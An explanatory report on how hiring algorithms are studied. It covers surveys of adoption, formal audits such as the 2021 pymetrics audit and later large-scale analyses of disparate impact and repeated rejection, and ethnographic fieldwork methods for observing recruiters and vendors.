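# Ethnographic Research on Hiring Algorithms

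## What are hiring algorithms, and what is an ethnography of them?

A hiring algorithm is software that searches for, scores, ranks, interviews or recommends job candidates. Some follow fixed rules, such as an online form that turns away anyone without a driving licence. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from examples, such as the records of the employer's current staff. An ethnography is a study based on prolonged observation of people in their own setting, usually combined with interviews and documents. An ethnographer of hiring algorithms spends weeks or months among the people who build, buy and use the software to see what they do with it.

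"Hiring algorithm" is a broader term than "AI", and many hiring algorithms in use are not AI. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), a report from Britain's Institute of Student Employers (ISE), distinguishes automation (preset rules that reject or advance a candidate) from AI (systems that learn from data). Among the graduate employers it surveyed, 57% of numerical reasoning tests ran fully automatically. AI-only systems were notable only in game-based assessments (15%) and some other psychometric tests (8%).

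### The hiring pipeline

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, divide recruiting into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer. They interviewed 22 people who recruit in the United States, then catalogued the AI functions of the tools that came up. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide the process slightly differently and add a stage after hiring, the evaluation of employees, because its data feed back into the tools. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are not fixed. For example, a program that scores CVs against a job description can help a recruiter find people to approach or screen out applicants.

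Hiring begins with job design, when a hiring manager, usually the new employee's future supervisor, decides what the job involves and a recruiter turns that into an advertisement. Recruiters may work in the employer's human resources (HR) department or for an outside agency. Generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text) is already common at this stage, and drafting job descriptions was the second most frequent AI function in Surati and colleagues' catalogue. AI can also help set the hiring criteria before anyone applies. One director of recruitment told the researchers that his team transcribes its conversation with the hiring manager, uses Google's Gemini to sort the transcript into themes, and uses AI to build the interview questions and scoring rubrics.

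Sourcing means searching for people who might apply, either by advertising or by approaching likely candidates directly. Filtering a database of candidates, the most common AI function in the same catalogue, belongs to this stage and predates ChatGPT. Advertising services also influence who sees a vacancy, and job platforms recommend openings to job seekers and candidates to recruiters. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces these recommendation systems from a 2006 model that considered both sides' preferences, through LinkedIn's large-scale ranking system of 2017, to neural networks that compare the wording of a résumé with that of a job description. The newest systems are recruiting agents, which keep track of a case, use tools such as web search, and choose their next step based on what they find. Some can also contact candidates.

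Next comes screening, where employers decide which applicants go further. The average posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to Fabris and colleagues, so the pressure to automate is obvious. Their survey of the field describes four families of tool:

- questionnaires, which may ask about hard requirements or try to measure personality;
- computer games, from which software estimates traits such as soft skills;
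- asynchronous video interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions and software infers traits from their words, tone or facial expressions;
- chatbots that put basic questions to applicants and schedule interviews.

Recruiters now also use general-purpose models alongside these specialised products. One recruiter in the Surati study asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a résumé and a job description. Another uses an AI agent that screens applicants by itself. It approves 15% of them, and she moves those applicants to interview almost without looking.

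Interviews are still mostly conversations between people, but Surati and colleagues found more functions specific to generative AI at this stage than at any other. Recruiters use it to write questions, transcribe the conversation and summarise the answers for the hiring manager. Vendors, which build hiring tools and sell them to employers, also offer software that scores interviews or conducts them. No participant explicitly mentioned using either kind, which suggests that a product's list of features may not show how recruiters work in practice.

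At the offer stage, a hiring manager picks a candidate. Surati and colleagues found no AI function for this step in the tools they examined, but Fabris and colleagues list some, including software that estimates how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. They probably disagree because Surati and colleagues' catalogue began with products that recruiters brought up, while Fabris and colleagues' survey began with the research literature.

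Some of the people involved never meet a candidate, such as the data scientists who build and adjust the models at a vendor or large employer. HR managers typically oversee recruiters and set the rules for using a tool, though they may have had little say in acquiring it. A December 2025 survey by SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, found that 52% of organisations leave HR out of their overall AI strategy. Applicants see the advertisement, the form or game, and eventually an answer, but mostly have to guess what happened in between.

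### How a match score is made

Many screening tools reduce an applicant to one number. Building such a tool usually starts with current employees. Suppose a call centre has 300 agents, and the employer picks out the 60 it considers most successful. All 300 play short computer games, and the software uses their play to score their attention, persistence and speed, each from 0 to 1. A data scientist then fits a model, which means running a procedure to find the trait weights that best separate the 60 from the other 240. Suppose the weights are 40 for attention, 50 for persistence and 10 for speed.

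An applicant now plays the same games and measures 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. Her match score is

40 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.9 = 71.

The employer also needs a cutoff, the score below which it rejects candidates or sets them aside. She goes through to a recruiter if the cutoff is 70, but not if it is 75. These numbers are invented, and real models often use many more measurements and more complicated formulas, but the ingredients are the same: examples of success, measured traits, a score and a cutoff.

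People chose every one of those ingredients. "Successful" might mean well rated by supervisors, but then any bias in the ratings passes into the weights. Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes can lower the ratings of women and Black employees. Length of service, another common target, looks more objective but may also partly reflect past discrimination, which has shaped where people live, since a long or unreliable commute can make a job less satisfying. The model also learns only from people whom the employer hired. If an applicant who scores 69 is rejected but would have been excellent, the data won't show it, so the tool has no way to correct the mistake.

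By contrast, nobody has fitted a percentage from ChatGPT to the performance of the employer's own staff. The recruiter supplies two documents and a prompt, and decides alone what counts as a high number. Even among purpose-built tools, the same score can mean different things. Zhao and Wei object to the catch-all phrase "AI match score" because it can cover an estimate of whether someone meets the stated requirements, a prediction of whether they will reply to a message, or a recommendation to interview them.

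### One score, two offices

Suppose two offices of the same company use the call-centre tool with the same cutoff of 70, and the applicant who scored 71 applies to both. The recruiter in the first office has 400 applications and two days to review them. She sorts the list by score, reads the top 20 and never reaches this applicant. The recruiter in the second office has 15 applications and thinks the games are silly. He reads every résumé, notices that the applicant once ran a help desk, and calls her that afternoon.

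The software did the same thing both times, but the workload, the recruiter's opinion of the tool and the habit of sorting a list differed, and none of these is in the code. A test of the software alone therefore cannot show what happens to applicants. This is the main reason to study hiring algorithms through fieldwork, in which a researcher observes and interviews people on site.

The usual test of the software is a formal audit, which systematically examines a tool against stated criteria, most often by comparing its outputs across groups of people or across repeated inputs. One common measure is the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which different groups pass a stage. An auditor who ran the same applicants through the tool in both offices would find that it gave identical results. An audit could also reveal whether the tool scored one group lower than another, an important pattern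 that an observer in either office could easily miss.

Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* that technical knowledge increasingly dominates the discussion of AI in hiring. They screened 389 publications from computing, management, social science and law, and judged 212 highly relevant. In their view, presenting AI as a cure for human bias also keeps attention on individual decision-makers and technical fixes, and away from inequalities built into organisations.

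An ethnographer would want to be in both offices while the recruiters worked through their lists. An interview study also produces quotations from recruiters, but it relies on what they report about their work. The Surati study, for example, interviewed each participant once, over Zoom, for about an hour, and asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire. One recruiter said that she does not necessarily double-check whom her AI filter removes, because she trusts it. That may be accurate, but nobody sat beside her to see how often she checked or whom the filter had removed. The study acknowledges that participants were recalling their use of AI after the fact, and that three withheld details because of company policy.

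Interviews reach more widely than ethnography. These 22 people came from eight sectors, whereas an ethnographer can rarely follow more than a few organisations closely. Recruiting interviewees is still hard and selective. The researchers wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn, and 19 took part. But prolonged observation lets a researcher compare what people say about a tool with what they do when a vacancy is overdue, and watch the same person use it on both good and bad days.

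A survey has even wider reach. Researchers ask hundreds or thousands of people the same fixed questions and count the answers. In the example, a survey would record that both offices use AI in hiring but would provide little information about the applicant with 71. It is the right method, though, for finding out how common the tools are.

### How common the tools are

The most useful recent figure for hiring in particular comes from SHRM, which found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. The same survey put the share using it anywhere in HR at 39%, and the share using it anywhere at all at 62%. Size matters a good deal: 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees use AI in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM drew its respondents from its own research panel and did not weight the answers to match the population of employers, so the 27% is a rough guide. (Its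 report even gives two sample sizes, 1,908 and 1,722.)

It is also unclear how much of that 27% involves judging applicants, because SHRM counts scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements as uses of AI, along with parsing résumés and matching candidates to jobs. A question about AI may well miss fixed-rule tools that automatically reject applicants. The figure could therefore be too high for software that decides who advances and too low for hiring algorithms as a whole.

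Other surveys give quite different numbers, largely because they measure different things. The law firm Littler Mendelson found that 54% of respondents to its 2026 employer survey used AI in HR (HR Dive, 2026), well above SHRM's 39%, but a law firm's respondents are probably not typical employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, gives better, nationally representative figures, but they cover AI in any business function. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is more relevant to job seekers, since large employers fill more jobs.

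The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the sample does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, a manufacturer that used AI only to screen job applicants could truthfully have answered no.

Estimates of AI use in British businesses depend on who is surveyed. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with at least 10 employees used some form of AI in June 2026. In surveys of senior executives, 71% of UK firms reported using it, a gap the ONS attributes partly to executives taking a broader view of the whole firm. Among employees, 55% told the ONS that they use AI for work or education. Some of them will be using it without any decision by their employer, so a count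 of firms that have adopted a hiring tool may miss a recruiter who pastes résumés into ChatGPT on her own initiative.

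## What do formal audits of hiring tools measure, and what do they leave out?

Surveys can estimate how many employers use hiring algorithms, but it takes a formal audit to test whether the tools treat applicants fairly, or even consistently. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) trace auditing to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. In the 1970s, testers posed as home seekers to see how landlords and sellers treated them. Later researchers mostly switched to correspondence studies, in which they send employers invented applications that differ only in some detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race.

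People now apply the term "algorithm audit" to almost any empirical study of software. Audits of hiring tools mostly compare outcomes across groups, control the tool's inputs, or inspect its code.

### How auditors test a hiring tool

Comparing outcomes can reveal a disparity even if the software never sees anyone's race or gender, because the other data it uses may differ between groups. US law calls this disparate impact, and an employer can be liable for it without intending to discriminate. An audit's result depends heavily on whose data the auditor uses. Vecchione and colleagues criticize an audit of the vendor HireVue for reporting no bias without describing the dataset behind that conclusion.

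Auditors can test cause more cleanly by controlling the inputs. An auditor might submit two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the scores differ consistently, the name must be responsible, and the tool is engaging in what the law calls disparate treatment. The auditor can also submit the same CV ten times to see whether the score changes. But many tools don't take names as an input, and when a tool scores applicants on a computer game, it is hard to fake how a particular kind of person would play. Some scholars also object that race and gender shape much of a person's life, so changing only the name on a CV leaves out most of what race and gender involve.

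Inspecting the code usually requires the vendor's cooperation. Auditors read the software and internal documents, and may watch staff build a model, so they can check a safeguard directly instead of inferring it from results. Vendors seldom volunteer this access. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes an older survey of public statements by 18 vendors, which found that the vendors rarely disclosed details of their methods.

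### The impact ratio, and how pooling can hide a disparity

Outcome comparisons usually rest on two fractions. The first is a group's selection rate:

selection rate = applicants in the group who pass ÷ all applicants in the group

The impact ratio then compares that rate with the most successful group's:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. A ratio that low gives regulators a reason to look further, but doesn't by itself show that an employer broke the law.

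Suppose an employer uses a hiring algorithm for two jobs, and 200 men and 200 women apply for each.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 (women) |
| Job B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 (men) |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures show no disparity. Averaging the ratios across jobs also hides the failures. Women's ratio is 0.67 in job A and 1.0 in job B, where they have the highest selection rate, so their average is 0.83, which passes.

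Pooling results across jobs can also show a gender disparity that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose a tool passes 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of gender. If 300 men and 100 women apply for the first job, and 100 men and 300 women apply for the second, 65% of men pass overall but 35% of women do.

A low ratio can also be a matter of luck when few people apply. Auditors therefore check whether the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, usually with this formula:

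z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. For job A, z is 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. With 20 men and 20 women and the same selection rates, z would be about 1.3, and the auditor couldn't rule out luck.

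### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

The best-documented audit done with a vendor's cooperation is of pymetrics, which sold game-based screening to large employers. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports how a team from Northeastern University examined the company's software in the summer of 2020.

The product worked much like the call-centre tool described earlier, except that the model compared the client's best employees (typically 50 to 100) with players from pymetrics' database. Before releasing the model, pymetrics tested it on a separate reference group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their gender and race. If any group's impact ratio was too low, company policy was to rebuild or abandon the model.

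The auditors wanted to know whether that policy worked. They spent a day with pymetrics staff, received internal manuals, and studied eight notebooks, the working files in which data scientists build models. One was a blank template and seven came from completed projects, including one with its full data. They asked five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or gender as an input?
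- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying bad data?
- Could a careless or malicious employee of pymetrics release one?
- Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the test?

The audit's findings were mostly reassuring. The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models received no demographic information. The auditors tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the data on a client's top performers, but every path through the code ended at the fairness test.

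Protection against pymetrics' own staff was weaker, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. They were more suspicious of how pymetrics handled missing data. It replaced a player's missing results with the median of all players, even though groups differed both in how they played and in how much data they lacked. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model they tested still passed.

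There are obvious reasons to doubt the audit's independence. pymetrics paid for it, picked most of the sample notebooks (at random, by its account), and employs four of the paper's eight authors. The auditors saw the problem and took precautions. The university received the money as a grant before the auditors delivered any findings. They published the contract, kept their tests secret from the company and had the final say over their report, though pymetrics got 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly. The paper also states that pymetrics did not alter the methods or results.

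These precautions make it unlikely that pymetrics bought a favourable verdict. A bigger concern is the scope of the audit, because pymetrics helped to choose the questions. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups, such as Black women. They also did not assess whether the games measured anything useful for the job, or review the annual checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

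The auditors also couldn't establish whether the reference group resembled real job seekers, partly because it contained only people who had chosen to answer a demographic survey. An internal pymetrics study suggested this self-selection wasn't distorting the results, but Wilson and colleagues thought only an ethnographic study of job seekers could settle the question.

### What happened to 3.4 million applicants

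Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied how pymetrics' models affected real job applicants. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics had the right to remove confidential information from the paper but not to veto its findings.

Each application had a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.90, well above the threshold.

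The researchers then calculated the ratios separately for each position and got different results. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against them. That count is corrected for the false positives expected in hundreds of tests; without the correction, it is 136. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883 positions. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed.

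Disparities by gender alone were rare. But when the researchers examined race and gender together, they found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The 2021 auditors had agreed not to examine race and gender in combination.

Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. That seems right for the counts, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

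The study's other main finding is that applicants were rejected from every position they applied to more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. The "monoculture" of the title means that many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so someone who fails one employer's screening may fail the others' too. pymetrics stored a player's results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently turned down the overall average of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is only about 21 people.

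Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers had pymetrics run about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each of them. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs each person might plausibly have wanted, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

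The finding that one model can turn the same person away at two companies is solid. The broader comparison is less convincing as evidence that sharing a vendor causes repeated rejection, because some people are weaker candidates, and several employers judging them independently might all say no. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. As a check, they analysed a correspondence study that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that its rejections looked independent. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. Some real applicants would probably face repeated rejection even if people did all the screening.

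### Did pooling mislead the 2021 auditors?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooled results had hidden these disparities. This is a fair criticism of the earlier analysis they target, in which pymetrics' own researchers reported aggregate results. Pooling also has some official support, since the guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

The criticism does not apply to the 2021 audit because the audit did not combine applicants for different jobs. Wilson and colleagues examined a test that each model had to pass separately before release. The 2026 paper does not claim that the criticism applies to the audit, which it cites as support for pymetrics' statement that the company tried to remove bias from every model.

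Models could pass the test and still produce disparities, probably because the people were different. The test used a reference group from pymetrics' database, while the 2026 study used whoever applied for the job, and a model can treat two groups alike in one population but not in another. Vecchione and colleagues had warned about this problem. Some of the 2026 positions may also have used customised or later models, which the auditors said their results did not cover. The annual checks should have caught at least some of these cases, but neither study shows whether they did or what pymetrics did next.

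The 2021 audit was probably right about the narrow question it covered, but customers may assume that "audited" means much more. Sarah Bana, one of the 2026 authors, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that buyers tend to take an audit's finding at face value, and that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

### The same CV, ten times

pymetrics' models at least gave the same answer whenever they received the same data. Tools built on language models may not. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two products that score CVs, Manatal and Talenteria, by signing up for free trials as an employer. It needed no help from either vendor.

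In the test described in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the testers created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. For each role, one staff member wrote a plain CV, which the testers submitted once to every listing, then ten times to a single listing. They then repeated the first round of submissions with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement and the staff members' employment histories.

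Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* (2026) found that two hiring products each gave different scores to identical CVs. On one of them, Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected. Both products also gave higher scores to CVs produced with ChatGPT, even though these left out the names of employers and universities.

The inconsistency is a serious finding, since no theory of merit can justify giving one CV two scores for the same job. Its practical effect is harder to judge. The testers set the cutoffs themselves, with automatic rejection below 6 out of 10, an interview from 6 to 9 and an offer above that. An employer that used the score only to decide which CVs to read first would do less harm. The evidence of a preference for ChatGPT's writing comes from two people's CVs, and those CVs also borrowed the wording of the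 advertisement, so the products may have given higher scores for matching words, whoever wrote them. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) gave a similar explanation and denied that it deliberately favours AI-written CVs.

The company also objected that the results were out of date. It had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to the GPT-5 family, changed its scoring and begun letting recruiters override scores. It releases a new version about once a month, so any audit of the tool will soon be outdated.

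Another disagreement was about how customers use the product. The testers set up "knockout" questions, which can eliminate an applicant automatically, and gave answers such as "Yeah" where the expected answer was "Yes". Talenteria replied that these questions are for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country, and that customers typically receive training. But Privacy International had found no such guidance on the setup page.

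Vecchione and colleagues describe a similar dispute over Amazon's face recognition software. When the American Civil Liberties Union showed that the software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs, Amazon said the testers should have used its recommended confidence threshold of 99%. The testers had used the default of 80%. Vecchione and colleagues want audits to test tools as people really use them, but an auditor first has to find out how people use them.

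### What better data could fix

Several of these weaknesses have statistical remedies. Auditors can report results by position, run the same CV many times, and use CVs from hundreds of people instead of two. With fuller demographic data, they could test more positions and more combinations of race and gender. Vendors could also publish the results of checks on models in use, so nobody has to rely on a reference group.

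Audits could also follow applicants further. Vecchione and colleagues call the usual correspondence study a "thin slice" of hiring, because it ends when an employer invites someone to interview. They cite an analysis of more than 100 such studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial additional discrimination after the invitation. An employer that kept good records could link its screening scores to interviews, offers and later performance.

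Even without an ethnographer, employers could find out about the excellent applicants whom a tool wrongly rejects. Bana suggests that they let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their score, and see how they fare. This would take some interview time.

### What someone has to observe

Other gaps would remain even with excellent data, because they concern what people do around the software. In *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, a qualitative study of Australian employers, Sheard argues that much is still unknown about the real, as opposed to theoretical, risks of these systems.

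An auditor can calculate the impact ratio at every cutoff, as Wilson and colleagues did for one model, which passed at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile. But pymetrics' clients could choose their own thresholds, and some saw red, yellow and green labels while others saw five bands. The software may record which setting a client chose. A researcher has to observe people at work, or at least ask them, to learn why they chose it or whether recruiters quietly lower the cutoff when a vacancy is urgent.

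Some candidates never face the tool. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, they used automated tools mainly for graduate posts and jobs with many applicants, and not for every candidate. An employee's referral can also let someone skip the screening, and some jobs go to acquaintances without being advertised. If a manager's friend skips the screening games, the impact ratio for the games stays the same, even though the hiring has become less fair. An auditor who has only the vendor's records won't know about the friend.

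Bommasani and colleagues say they don't know how hiring managers used the recommendations. They treat "not recommended" as a rejection, reasoning that nobody can read the 2,404 applications that an average position received. That assumption is reasonable, but they also cite research on smaller applicant pools in which candidates from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Computer logs could show how often a recruiter opens a low-scoring application, but not what she is looking for or what would change her mind.

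Vecchione and colleagues cite Lauren Rivera's ethnography of hiring at elite firms as evidence of this kind. Rivera distinguished nine stages, from recruitment to the final deliberation, and found that privileged applicants had an advantage throughout. Part of that advantage came from their manner in interviews, which no test of CVs could have detected.

It is also unclear whether the trait a tool measures is relevant to the job. Statistical comparisons of scores with later performance can help, but the answer again depends on how the employer defines success. At pymetrics, a job analyst worked out that definition with the client. Wilson and colleagues said that, as computer scientists, they weren't equipped to evaluate the games. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury have proposed a matrix to help auditors at least identify the assumptions behind such tools.

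In one of pymetrics' games, applicants inflate balloons that may pop, which measures their tolerance for risk. Bana passed on a friend's remark that risk aversion looks very different in someone at the poverty line than in someone who has never missed a meal. An audit might show that cautious players score lower and are more often Black. A researcher would have to know what people in the job do to judge whether caution makes anyone worse at it.

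## How is fieldwork on a hiring algorithm carried out, and how far can it be trusted?

A researcher may need months to find out what a job really involves or why a recruiter lowers a cutoff. Suppose a sociologist wants to know why the two offices of the call-centre company treated the applicant with a score of 71 so differently.

### From access to a written account

The sociologist first needs access, which usually means persuading a manager and then the company's lawyers. She and the company have to agree on what she may attend, which documents she may copy, what she will call the company in print and whether it can see a draft. She can reasonably let the company correct errors and remove trade secrets, but a veto over her findings would make them hard to believe. Recruiters should also decide for themselves whether to take part, which is awkward when their boss has already agreed. If she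 wants to watch the vendor build the tool, she has to negotiate that separately, probably with less success. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, warns that access is especially difficult where engineers build the software.

Nobody can watch a whole hiring process at once, so she has to pick something to follow.

| What she follows | What she can learn | What she will probably miss |
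|---|---|---|
| A weekly hiring meeting | How recruiters and managers argue about candidates, and whether anyone mentions the score | What a recruiter decides alone at her desk |
| A score | Who set the cutoff, and how 71 becomes a green label on a screen | Candidates who never play the games |
| A candidate | How long each step takes, and who handles the application | Whether the case is typical |
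| A software version | Why the vendor changed the model, and what recruiters noticed | Habits that survive every update |

The ethnographer then watches, often for a long time. Researchers spent about two years studying the hiring algorithm at MultiCo, a pseudonym for a large multinational. During the day she jots down fragments, and in the evening writes them up as field notes, keeping what happened separate from what she thinks it meant. One entry might record that at 10:14 a recruiter sorted the list by score and opened the top 12 files, that at 11:02 a manager called about an overdue vacancy, and that at 11:10 the recruiter lowered the cutoff from 70 to 65. A separate memo might suggest that urgency lowers the cutoff. If the ethnographer had written only "recruiter lowered her standards under pressure", she couldn't later consider another explanation, such as that the recruiter always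 widens the search after finishing the top of the list.

Interviews work better after this kind of observation, because the sociologist can ask about a particular event. "Why did you change the cutoff at ten past eleven?" will probably get a more useful answer than "How do you use the score?" She also interviews people who weren't in the room, such as the manager who originally set the cutoff at 70. Documents help too, especially those that predate her arrival. The contract, the vendor's training slides and the software's log of cutoff changes may contradict what people remember.

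After a few months she has hundreds of pages, and she starts coding them, which means labelling passages so that she can compare similar events. She might find that 31 of the 40 passages labelled "cutoff changed" follow a call from a manager. The other nine deserve the most attention because they may show that her explanation is wrong or incomplete.

After coding, she usually goes back to the office. Christin describes ethnographers as going back and forth between fieldwork, notes and reading, with their research question changing along the way. Once the question is clear, they look for people and cases that differ as much as possible on the point that interests them. Our sociologist would look for a recruiter with no deadlines, and perhaps a new one who hasn't yet learned the office's habits. When new observations keep repeating the old ones, she has reached what ethnographers call saturation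 and can think about leaving. There is no formula for recognizing saturation, and she can mistake boredom or an expiring access agreement for it.

She also puts everything on a timeline. Suppose recruiters in the second office tell her that they stopped trusting the games in March, when an update gave a popular temporary worker a score of 40. If her notes from January already show them skipping the score column, the update can't be the only reason. This is why she needs to write down version numbers and dates, even when they seem unimportant.

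Another researcher in the same offices would collect somewhat different material. Christin notes that an ethnographer's gender, race, class and age affect whom she can reach and how people see her, and that her values affect what she notices. A former recruiter might hear about shortcuts that nobody would mention to a computer scientist, but might also find them too normal to write down. Ethnographers describe their position and its likely effects, which helps readers judge the account but doesn't remove those effects.

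### Three strategies for software that nobody can open

A researcher with good access to an office may still learn little about the software. Christin lists four reasons: companies keep their code secret, most people can't read code, machine learning produces rules that even programmers can't interpret, and many systems are too large for anyone to trace one decision through them. She suggests studying what happens between the software and the people around it, and offers three strategies for doing so.

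Christin calls one of these methods refraction, after the way light changes direction when it passes from air into water. The researcher looks for changes as an algorithm moves from one group of people to another. In her fieldwork in American and French newsrooms, Christin found that journalists used similar reader-counting software in very different ways. Some dismissed the figures as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as democratic feedback.

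At the call-centre company, a researcher could follow an applicant's score of 71 from person to person. The vendor's data scientist considers it a rough estimate and has little confidence in the difference between 71 and 69. The HR manager's screen shows any score above 70 in green. A recruiter then tells the hiring manager that "the system liked her". Nobody has lied or changed the score, but the hiring manager doesn't hear how uncertain it is.

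Another strategy is comparison. Christin and Sarah Brayne compared predictive software in police departments and criminal courts. Police officers and legal professionals had similar fears about it, including closer surveillance by managers and job loss. But police departments, which are strongly hierarchical, implemented the software more strictly than the courts did.

A researcher studying the call-centre tool might add a hospital group that uses the same games to hire receptionists. If recruiters at both employers complain that they can't explain a score to a rejected applicant, the tool is a likely cause. If only the call-centre recruiters stick closely to the cutoff, the researcher should look at how their managers supervise them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a hospital and a call centre differ in many other ways. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and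 the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, add that a comparison can depend on whom the ethnographer happens to meet. Christin also thinks comparison can shed light on an algorithm's inner workings, however secret they are. That seems too optimistic for a match score, since watching recruiters wouldn't reveal whether attention has a weight of 40 or 50.

The last strategy, triangulation, means using algorithms to help with the fieldwork. When Christin and Rebecca Lewis studied YouTube creators who cover celebrity feuds, they contacted every relevant creator that YouTube, Twitter and Instagram recommended. They also kept following the creators online after the main round of interviews, so they never completely left the field.

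A researcher of the call-centre tool could play the games herself and ask several recruiters to interpret her score. She could use the ranking to choose cases, such as applicants just above and just below 70, or people who got the job despite a score of 50. She might find other employers that use the games through job alerts, and after she leaves, she could follow changes to the tool in the vendor's release notes. But relying on the software in these ways may bias her sample towards the people it favours. If she finds applicants to interview through a job platform's recommendations, for example, she'll mostly meet people the platform already makes visible.

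### Systems with many sites and many secrets

Researchers often can't observe the work on a hiring algorithm in a single office. A vendor may build a model in one country with data from another, and an employer's recruiters may work from home. The anthropologist Nick Seaver faced a similar problem when he studied music recommendation. His 2017 article *Algorithms as Culture* recommends "scavenging", or piecing together evidence from wherever it turns up. *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* (Carrigan, 2019) lists off-the-record chats with engineers, press releases, mailing lists, patent applications and hackathons among Seaver's sources. Seaver also relied heavily on interviews. According to the blog inkdroid, some people gave the company's official account at first and "spilled the beans" only after several conversations.

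If the vendor of the call-centre games refused to let our sociologist in, she could read its patents and its job advertisements for data scientists, watch its sales staff demonstrate the product at trade fairs, and interview former employees. She would also record the refusals. If the company let her attend recruiter training but not the meeting where managers set the cutoff, she would learn which decision it considers sensitive.

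Scavenging suits some questions better than others. Seaver argues that corporate secrecy need not limit the evidence for a researcher who cares more about the lasting culture around algorithms than about one algorithm's exact configuration. But a researcher asking whether a tool is unfair to Black women may need that configuration, or at least the tool's results. Patents are also weak evidence of what a vendor sells, because companies patent many things they never build.

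Seaver also advises researchers to listen carefully to how people talk. Different people speak for a company, so a press release about "removing bias" may come from someone who has never met the engineers. Engineers also joke, and critics sometimes take the jokes literally. Staff at the music company Seaver studied used the word "algorithm" loosely for various features of the whole system. When a recruiter says that the algorithm rejected someone, she might mean the model, the cutoff her manager chose, or a form that rejects anyone without a driving licence, so the sociologist has to ask which she means.

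In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver describes a programmer called Brad who built automatic radio stations. Brad tested a new setting by listening to the result. If he liked it, he asked his teammates to listen, then the product manager, then the rest of the company and small groups of users, and any of them could send him back to revise it. Seaver concludes that when no human is visible in the loop, "you just need to look for a bigger loop". A screening tool that rejects applicants overnight still depends on people who chose the cutoff, defined a good employee and will hear from managers who dislike the new hires.

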